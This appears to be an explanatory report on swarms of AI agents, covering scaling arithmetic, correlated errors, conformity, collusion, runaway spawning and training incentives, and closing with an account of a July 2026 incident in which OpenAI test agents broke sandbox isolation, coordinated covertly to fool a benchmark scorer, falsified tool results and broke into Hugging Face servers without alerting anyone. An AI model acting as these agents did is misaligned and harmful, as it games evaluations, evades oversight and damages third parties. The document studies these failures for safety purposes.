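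The paper reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a team with an orchestrator. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how often teams fail. Separate agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and lone agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Teams with an orchestrator failed on 53.7%, about the same as lone agents. The amplification figures also had no significant relationship with success once the analysis controlled for the other coordination measures. An orchestrator that checks results does seem to prevent some errors, but across these six benchmarks the benefit only made up for the drawbacks of coordinating.

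### What more agents buy

Anthropic tested teams of 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents for the Claude Opus 5.5 system card. According to Understanding AI, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten, and later gains were much smaller. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30. The smaller teams caught up when they had more time, which suggests that going from 10 agents to 100 mostly made the work faster.

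Wang and colleagues found that a team of 100 agents scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks where they tried very large teams. The agents shared a forum where any of them could post notes, and nobody assigned the work. Splitting the 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten and keeping the best team's result beat the single team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

A little statistics explains most of this. Suppose the scores of a lone agent or a team follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If N of them work independently, the expected best score is

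μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for 100. On the graph task, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten had 79.0 and 8.5. With 100 agents to spend, the formula gives

- 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51, or about 81.7, for 100 lone agents
- 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54, or about 92.1, for ten teams of ten.

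The teams get fewer draws, but working together raises the mean by more than the lost draws would have added. A single team of 100 gets only one draw, so its expected score is just its mean. The formula correctly predicted whether teams or lone agents would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. Its errors came mostly from overestimating lone agents whose scores were far from normally distributed, for example because many runs failed outright.

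In the actual runs, ten teams of ten agents beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The gain was greatest on tasks where lone agents rarely made progress. On a task that involved formalizing a hard mathematical proof, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8. Wang and colleagues also tried putting one agent in charge of assigning the work, and these teams did worse than those without a manager, but they had not trained the manager for the job. Still, a developer who claims that a trained orchestrator helps should show that it beats both a lone agent and a group of equals with a shared forum.

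It is less clear whether teams can do things that a lone agent never could. Understanding AI describes a paper of 17 September 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams scored higher on some benchmarks than lone agents with plenty of time and resources, and finished one task that the lone agent never did. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an average team of ten also beat the best of ten lone agents on 8 of 12 tasks. But all 12 tasks had a scorer to guide the work, and the Microsoft and Berkeley researchers also found that teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress. Neither result is much evidence about tasks without such a check.

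### Ord's estimate and the Navier–Stokes run

Economists measure how well a job divides among workers with an exponent λ, where N workers finish the job N^λ times as fast as one. Doubling the number of workers halves the time if λ = 1 and saves no time if λ = 0. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he says is about the same as for human teams.

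Total work is the number of agents, N, multiplied by the time they take, so it grows as N / N^λ, or N^(1−λ). At λ = 0.6, 100 agents are 100^0.6 ≈ 16 times as fast as one and do 100^0.4 ≈ 6.3 times as much work.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times as fast, 3.2 times the work | 4.0 times as fast, 2.5 times the work | 5.0 times as fast, 2.0 times the work |
| 100 | 10 times as fast, 10 times the work | 16 times as fast, 6.3 times the work | 25 times as fast, 4.0 times the work |
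| 10,000 | 100 times as fast, 100 times the work | 251 times as fast, 40 times the work | 631 times as fast, 16 times the work |

For 100 agents, this seemingly narrow range is the difference between 4 and 10 times the work. λ also depends on the task. Anthropic reports that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on one another, as they do in large software projects. Real tasks also often have a maximum speedup, which a power law does not include. The physics proof, with its chain of five dependent subtasks, could run at most 1.6 times as fast with any number of agents, unless someone found a way to divide it more finely.

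Moonshot AI's figures aren't enough to make a similar estimate for K2.5. A 4.5-fold speed-up would fit λ = 0.6 if about 12 sub-agents were working at once, but a λ of only about 0.33 if 100 were. To know which is right, we would need the number of sub-agents active in the runs that produced the speed-up.

The largest swarm publicly described so far had 10,000 agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that these agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in a few days. The company was describing its own unreleased model, and an announcement can't establish that a proof is correct.

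Even if the proof is right, it is little evidence of how much using 10,000 agents helped. Noam Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence the run needed so many, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are so expensive. He also said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," and gave most of the credit to the model's strength. Brown has good access to the facts, but his 10% is a judgement, since there is no run with fewer agents to compare against.

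Ord's λ allows a rough estimate of that missing run. If λ stayed at 0.6 at this scale, 1,000 agents would take about four times as long as 10,000, so a three-day result would take about twelve days, but they would do 60% less work in total. If 1,000 agents would have finished nearly as soon, λ must be close to zero at that scale, and most of the other 9,000 agents raised the cost without saving much time.

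## How failures arise when many agents act at once

Some swarm failures are mistakes a lone agent could also make, but running many agents makes them more likely or more damaging. Others can happen only with several agents, such as when two rewrite the same file.

Several recent papers build on MAST, a classification of failures that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri's team annotated more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the work. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a narrower scheme, AgentAsk, which covers only hand-offs from one agent to another. Its four categories are data gaps, references that drift, corrupted signals and gaps in capability.

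Such schemes are better for describing failures than for counting them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, studied only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so its taxonomy can't show how often the same faults occur in successful runs. The schemes also focus on how a team fails at its own task. A swarm that finished its task but overloaded someone's website would not clearly fit any of MAST's three groups.

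### Rare acts become likely

Suppose each agent in a run has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful, such as deleting a folder it was only supposed to read. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one of N agents does it is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

| Agents | Chance of at least one harmful act |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 26% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

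Small tests can easily miss an act that only one agent in 1,000 commits. A developer who tests 300 agents will miss it 74% of the time, and needs about 3,000 trials without the act to be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.1%.

The arithmetic is certain, but applying it to real swarms rests partly on argument, because the experiments tested single models answering many queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to predict when rare behaviours, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis, would appear among up to a thousand times as many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that many more questions produced a harmful answer when asked repeatedly than when asked once.

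The risk of harm depends on the number of opportunities for it. If each action carries a risk, one agent that does the work of 300 runs the same risk as a swarm of 300. In that case, the swarm is more dangerous because it usually does more work in total and leaves less time to notice the first mistake before others follow.

The agents may not be independent either. If all 300 have the same flaw and meet the same trigger, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them do the harmful thing at once. Both cases average 0.3 harmful acts per run, but independent agents cause occasional single incidents, while identical ones very rarely cause one 300 times as large. Agents that exchange messages, like those that attacked Hugging Face, can also prompt one another to join in.

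### Copies share mistakes

An orchestrator can ask several sub-agents the same question and take the majority answer. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 94%

If they always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the other four agents add nothing.

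Sub-agents are often copies of one model, and experiments suggest that copies come close to this worst case. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program was correct. When they sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. Errors from open-weight models of different families had an average correlation of about 0.6.

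In their simplest model, a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents still goes wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where p is each agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 14%. Even endless voters from different families would therefore only cut the error rate from 20% to 14%, whereas independent voters would cut it to zero.

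*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same limit as a number of voters. If γ is the correlation between any two agents' votes being right, n agents are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. With γ = 0.2, 100 agents are worth about 4.8, and no number of agents is worth more than 5. (Li and Hai's ρ describes underlying scores rather than the votes themselves, so the two correlations aren't interchangeable.)

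Agents that work in sequence can fail together too. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, had two copies of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model work on the same missions, with the first handing over to the second. In 90% of the missions where either failed, both did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link between their failures, but choosing one from a different company had no clear further benefit. Some joint failures may have happened because the first agent passed an error to the second, rather than because both had the same blind spot.

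Mixing models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote failed to select an available correct answer on 14.1%.

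### Conflicting changes

Two agents that save the same file can erase each other's changes. If the file is a shared list of finished tasks, a third agent may then repeat a task whose entry was erased.

In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) reproduced this kind of loss in experiments with coding agents and a tracker kept in an ordinary file. With that tracker, 78% of the agents' work repeated a teammate's task. Sarkar's own tool, grite, reduced that to zero, but these results come from a developer testing his own product. The records also showed lock starvation, in which an agent cannot access something because other agents keep it locked.

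When agents rewrite the same part of a file, the number of conflicts grows with the number of agents. In a scripted test in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), n agents rewriting one file produced n − 1 merge conflicts, for n up to 32. Warning the agents about overlapping edits made no difference, because each warning arrived after the edit.

Conflicts that the merging software doesn't detect are more dangerous. In one *CooperBench* (2026) run, agent A added two functions to a module while agent B rewrote a class in the same region. B expected the versions to combine cleanly, and the software reported no conflicts. But A's functions were missing from the merged file, and the program failed when it tried to import one of them.

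Changes can also clash without touching the same lines, as when one agent builds on a definition that another has changed. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) deliberately built such cases from 12 helper functions in Django, a web framework. In 97% of them, changes that worked separately failed together. The rate in ordinary projects is unknown, and few pairs of changes taken from real projects still had the problem after review.

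Agents in real projects have many chances to make conflicting changes. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a set of 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents, of which 79% were open at the same time as another agent's. The paper also reports re-merging 716 overlapping pairs, of which 167 (23%) had conflicts in the text. The sample deliberately included many pairs from different kinds of agent, so 23% isn't the general rate.

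Conflicts between requests are harder still. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested parallel agents that were each given part of a job and not told about each other. Depending on how the software combined their work, they succeeded on 51% to 54% of jobs with complementary parts and 10% to 16% of jobs with contradictory parts. In tests of open-weight models on the contradictory jobs, the best parallel arrangement succeeded on 28%, compared with 60% when each agent finished before handing over to the next.

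The same problem affects services outside the codebase. If one agent restarts a database while another is copying records into it, the copy may be incomplete even if both agents follow their instructions correctly. This example is inferred from how such services work, while the evidence above comes from code.

### Errors and opinions from peers

An agent that reads a colleague's report has to decide whether to believe it. If each of k colleagues repeats the same error, and each has an independent chance q of convincing the agent, the chance that the agent adopts it is

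1 − (1 − q)^k

If each colleague independently has a 20% chance of convincing an agent of an error, four colleagues together have a 59% chance. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) uses a similar calculation to model how errors spread, and tests the model by planting an error in the first agent's instructions. In frameworks that pass work along a chain, the error spread step by step. An orchestrator can also spread errors by copying one sub-agent's mistake into the instructions for the next fifty.

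Conformity is the tendency to give up one's own answer because others agree on a different one. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1951 study, people went along with a unanimous wrong group in about 32% of the critical trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) introduced an early benchmark for conformity in language models.

A larger experiment followed in 2026. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, first had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone. They then told the models what their supposed peers had answered. The table gives the share of initially right answers that the models exchanged for the peers' wrong one:

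| Peers | General knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one right dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four, all wrong and stating certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |

Some of the initial answers were lucky guesses, which agents give up easily. But even among answers that agents kept when one peer was wrong, they changed 14.7% in general knowledge and 34.4% in hard science when four peers were wrong.

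Larger models didn't conform less. More accurate models conformed less on the two multiple-choice tests, but accuracy and conformity were only weakly linked on factual recall. In recall, the models abandoned answers that were numbers or dates more readily than answers that were people's names. This matters for research swarms, because their sub-agents often report facts that another agent can't work out for itself, such as a company's founding date. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for current systems, because the peers were scripts, the models had to answer immediately without reasoning, and no model had more than 70 billion parameters.

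Making models more stubborn can also make them reject corrections they need. One published method helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers in general knowledge, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a right answer from peers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) found that agreement among peers misled models that had been right more easily than it corrected models that had been wrong. Describing a peer as an authority made models more likely to choose its answer, whether or not it was right. Instructions from an orchestrator might have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

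Conformity also appears when real agents replace scripts. In *POIROT* (2026), agents voted on which member of their team had caused a failure. They were unanimous in 0% to 39% of cases when they voted without seeing each other's assessments, and in 30% to 79% after reading them, depending on the model and benchmark. With one model, individual votes became more accurate but the team's verdict didn't, because the agents no longer contributed independent opinions.

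Collusion goes further than conformity, since the agents cooperate at someone else's expense. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), some agents playing games accepted a secret channel and used it to share private information, name targets and promise to protect each other, without being prompted to make those promises. But the agents were competing, so the experiment is weak evidence about teams with one goal. *Colosseum* (2026) provides a method for auditing cooperative teams, and distinguishes collusion requested in a prompt from collusion that emerges without a request. It also allows for collusion on paper, where agents try to collude but their actions have almost no effect.

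### Runaway spawning and spending

If sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, the total can grow very quickly. If each agent starts ten others, the first three levels below the orchestrator contain 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sub-agents. A proof-writing call in Lu and colleagues' physics project cost $8 on average, so one call per sub-agent at that price would cost $8,880.

A swarm can grow large even when each agent starts fewer than one other agent on average. If that average is m, the average size of the whole swarm, including the first agent, is 1 / (1 − m), which gives 2 agents for m = 0.5, 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. When m reaches 1, the average size has no limit. A small change in behaviour, such as starting a second checker whenever the first one is unsure, could therefore turn a small swarm into a huge one. Letting only the orchestrator start agents prevents this kind of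 growth, but the orchestrator can still launch one group after another.

A spending limit may fail if each agent checks it separately. Suppose $50 remains in a shared budget and 100 agents check it at the same moment. Each sees enough money for a $10 call and makes one, so together they spend $1,000. As with the overwritten task list, each agent acts on information that the others are about to change.

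These examples are theoretical, but milder forms of the problem have occurred in practice. Early versions of Anthropic's Research feature started dozens of sub-agents for trivial queries. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of team designs, a lone agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with an orchestrator took 27.7, and a team that also let its sub-agents talk to each other took 44.3. They estimate that doubling the number of agents more than triples the turns, but they tested at most nine agents, so the estimate may not hold for hundreds.

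### Harm as the sum of permitted acts

Suppose a developer allows each agent to send up to 60 requests a minute to any website. If 100 agents use the same small site at once, they can send it 6,000 requests a minute. That could make the site unusable for everyone else, although no agent has broken its limit and each agent's log looks normal. Making the individual agents more reliable wouldn't help, because none of them has made a mistake.

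Information can accumulate in the same way. One sub-agent finds a private person's employer, another finds their street and a third finds the times of their running club. Each search may be acceptable, but a stranger could use the combined report to find that person alone. Each sub-agent sees only its own subtask, so only the orchestrator, or someone watching the whole run, could notice the danger.

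The arguments for both cases rest on arithmetic and on how swarms divide work. They apply equally to trained and untrained orchestrators, but a trained one may create larger swarms if its reward encouraged parallel work.

### What training adds

Training can make any of these failures more common if the failure increases the reward. Copies of a model share the same weights, so an update to the model changes all of them. If training raised the chance of a harmful shortcut from 0.1% to 1% per agent, the chance that at least one of 300 independent agents takes it would rise from 26% to 95%.

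Zhang lists several problems that other researchers have reported in multi-agent training. When training rewards successful tool calls, agents make many unnecessary ones. When the judge is a model from the same family as the one in training, the two can drift together until the judge's score is a poor measure of quality. Zhang calls this verifier collusion, though shared errors can cause it without any secret agreement. These observations concern wasted work and misleading scores, and it is an inference that such problems lead to harm outside the system.

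A penalty for time can teach an agent to skip checks. Suppose a final check takes ten steps and raises the chance of a right answer from 90% to 95%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, minus 0.01 for each step, the check adds 0.05 to the average reward and subtracts 0.10, so training favours skipping it. Skipping it may be sensible when a mistake only spoils an answer. But training still favours skipping the check when it would prevent the deletion of a customer's files, if the reward doesn't include that loss.

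**Concealed failure.** Suppose three of ten sub-agents can't open the pages they need. If the orchestrator tells them to report such problems, seven of the ten subtasks count as finished. If it tells them always to return their best answer, all ten may count as finished. With the weight of 0.1 assumed earlier for PARL's finish reward, the second instruction earns an extra 0.03, unless the guesses spoil the final result. PARL's sub-agents are frozen, so they can't learn to hide failures, but the orchestrator can learn to write instructions that hide them. In joint training, the sub-agents could learn to hide failures too. Moonshot AI's plan to reduce the finish reward to zero removes this incentive late in training, but the learned behavior may remain.

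In designs such as AOrchestra, where the orchestrator chooses each sub-agent's tools, it can learn to grant more permissions than sub-agents need. Suppose sub-agents finish 90% of their subtasks when they can only read a database and 98% when they can also change it. A reward for finished subtasks favours letting all of them change it, even if few need to, because the reward doesn't account for the danger of unused permissions.

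All three incentives follow from the reward formulas, but this doesn't show that any trained orchestrator has acquired these habits. The closest observed case is the presentation-making agent in *Learning to Present*, which kept calling a tool that always reported success. That case involved a single agent, and the result was useless work rather than harm.

An orchestrator trained with one size of team may also be unprepared for another. Zhang cites the step from K2.5 to the larger swarms of K2.6 as an example, and notes that few researchers have studied how well an orchestrator's skills carry over between team sizes. A website may tolerate the request rate of 100 agents but not of 300, and an orchestrator trained only with the smaller team has had no chance to learn this.

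### When a team is safer than one agent

Narrow subtasks can limit the damage an agent could do. If only five of 300 sub-agents can delete files, and each of the five has a 0.1% chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful deletion is 0.5%, compared with 26% if all 300 could delete files. A lone agent would need every permission the task requires and would keep them throughout.

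Isolated contexts can similarly stop errors from spreading. A lone agent that reads a misleading page keeps it in its context for the rest of the task, or at least until the system summarises that context. In a swarm, the page reaches one sub-agent, and the orchestrator may notice that this sub-agent's report disagrees with the others. The difference between separate and informed voting in *POIROT* suggests that isolation also keeps agents from conforming when they vote. Neither benefit is guaranteed, because an orchestrator can pass on the misleading claim, and copies of one model may misread the page in the same way.

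Cross-checking has some experimental support. Kim and colleagues found that teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than lone agents on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis, where numbers are easy to compare. Teams whose agents worked separately without checking made 4.6% more errors than lone agents. But the success rates given earlier show that fewer factual errors didn't lead to more completed tasks overall.

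Voting can also work well when agents fail in different ways. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), three agents extracted hazard codes for chemicals, and a majority vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes returned no codes and a small Qwen model sometimes left one out, but the two never failed in the same run. The vote failed only once, when a server error removed one agent and one of the remaining two left out a code.

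The benefits of isolation therefore depend on the job. Agents that each check a company's founding date are more useful if they can't see each other's answers. Agents that edit the same program or query the same website need information about what the others are doing, because an isolated agent can't detect that another agent has changed the function it is using, or that 99 others are already sending requests.

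## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into Hugging Face's computer systems. OpenAI had not given its agents an orchestrator and had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and the attack grew out of what they organised through those messages.

The fullest accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the break-in and the models' training, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers how the agents reasoned and worked together. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

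### From a package store to a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws. Each agent gets a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. Some tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't give access to the flag. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs.

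From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. But the sandboxes all fetched software from the same internal package store, where agents could see one another's activity.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the store, so it left a request for ideas there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." By the end of 13 July, the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

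Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested how the benchmark generated its flags, and another later confirmed it. The agents could now produce the flag for any task without solving it. They kept working because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. (Words like "expect" describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning.) They spent most of the next few days trying to get past such a check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI didn't run one, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks.

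### How roles and rules formed

About ten hours after the first message, a newer agent joined with the same task and a much larger budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], where the brackets mark a redaction. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research.

PHASEONE[big] then did much of what an orchestrator does. It divided the problem of fooling the scorer into three projects: replacing the target program with an easier one, altering the records, and interfering with the grading. After complaining in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts," it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. However, it could not control which agents existed or what tools they had, and nothing forced them to accept its assignments.

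METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

Some agents looked for others near the end of their budgets and asked them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks. One volunteer, agent 53927, tried to force its computing environment to restart and never posted again. Other agents soon posted warnings on the board not to repeat the test.

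A few volunteers described this as altruism, but many had little to lose. Agents that had already seen their flag expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did. One that still had a large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The agents also developed rules for shared work. They used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan. In one team, only one agent was supposed to change a shared file. When the file disappeared and that agent didn't respond, a teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file from its own copy. The rules worked less well when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead because nobody had replied. Agents also sometimes overwrote each other's work, as coding agents have done in experiments.

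Other conventions spread by imitation. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. The first mailbox received no messages, but other agents copied the second. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them published keys that day, though one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

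This cooperation produced some results that a lone agent probably could not have reached. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scorer. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped, which let the others learn how the scoring began. But METR also says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

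### The attack

The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced this and shared the result, and the proportion of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

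That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It and several others began coordinating the attack and assigning agents to "lanes". According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

The 90% figure covers only agents that were already using the board, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never did. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would be 6% of them. Most of those 1,200 had been looking for ways to cheat on impossible tasks, so the figure doesn't show how a typical agent would respond to an invitation to join an attack.

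Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, for reasons METR couldn't establish. By early that morning, all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators had stopped. Activity then fell sharply, but many ordinary participants had also stopped, so the fall doesn't show whether the group depended on its coordinators.

Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking the attack to its own agents, and it disclosed this publicly the next day.

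### Why the agents joined

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for benchmark answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report also says they were looking for solutions. METR found that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked. It had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each agent:

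| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the top two reasons. When the model chose one main reason for each agent, it chose interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. METR didn't check these labels in detail, but its interpretation fits the rest of the record, since many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

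Only a quarter of the agents gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining, so most seem not to have waited for a coordinator to send them.

In their reasoning, agents often called the group a "collective" and its members "peers". They usually shared findings that didn't help with their own tasks. METR saw few explicit trades and no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. Being in a group also made it easier for agents to dismiss doubts. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

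### Objections

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their task, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one that called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials.

One objection did change what the group did. An agent had gained access to an email account and considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the plan.

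No agent in the transcripts alerted a human. METR searched about 1,300 of the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report but didn't look for one. In one case, an agent that found an exposed private key posted a warning on the message board instead.

The agents tried to conceal their cheating. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified tool results, although the ones METR found were all small tests. The agents' reasoning about this focused almost entirely on fooling the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious changes to Hugging Face's code.

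### Limits of the evidence

Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents involved, for most of the analysis. They found that the model often adopted the agents' point of view, and METR warns that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report.

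This uncertainty about coordination is one reason to be careful with the word "swarm". METR puts it in quotation marks, while OpenAI writes of an "agent collective" and calls the incident the first known case of such a collective attacking without authorisation. When one of the agents found the board, it wrote, "Wow huge distributed agent swarm." The group was a swarm in the broad sense, though not under Gao and colleagues' narrower definition. Neither term should suggest a single plan, since the agents worked on several projects and sometimes got in each other's way.

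### Competing explanations

Faulty isolation, missing safeguards, general capability and multi-agent training are four compatible explanations for the attack. The evidence for each supports a different part of the account.

Faulty isolation gave the agents the shared channel they needed to cooperate, but it doesn't explain why they used it to help one another. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents that were using the store as a message board, but decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. After an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted with an empty store, but the people in charge of incident response didn't know how significant the messages were. Two days later the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging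 Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

Missing safeguards help explain why nothing stopped the agents. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. In later tests, OpenAI found that its product's usual instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. These tests were preliminary, OpenAI was testing its own safeguards, and the results give little evidence about where the behaviour came from. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough with 700 agents, since a hundredth of them is still seven, and a single agent found both the credentials and the first way to read Hugging Face's files.

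General capability explains how the attack got so far. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws and combined them within hours, which weaker models might not have managed. Impossible tasks and persistence matter more in explaining why the agents looked for flaws in the first place. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

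Multi-agent training is the most direct explanation for the cooperation. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI says was "trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration." Its training overlapped with the period when the earlier message board existed. When OpenAI reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents had used improvised channels while the official messaging tool was off, and training had reinforced the behaviour. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious violations, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that agents developed the habit through training with the official tool.

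This evidence is specific, and OpenAI had little to gain by publishing it. But it comes from the company's own review and includes no comparison with a similar model trained without the tool. The research model's 95% share doesn't show that training made the difference either, because neither report gives the number of agents OpenAI launched with each model. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but if it launched 19 times as many agents with the research model, a 95% share would be expected even if the two models behaved alike.

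METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate this question after serious incidents. In this case, a useful experiment would give the same impossible tasks and the same shared store to the research model and to a version trained without the communication tool. METR couldn't test even the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, including for its own researchers.

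### What this means for trained orchestrators

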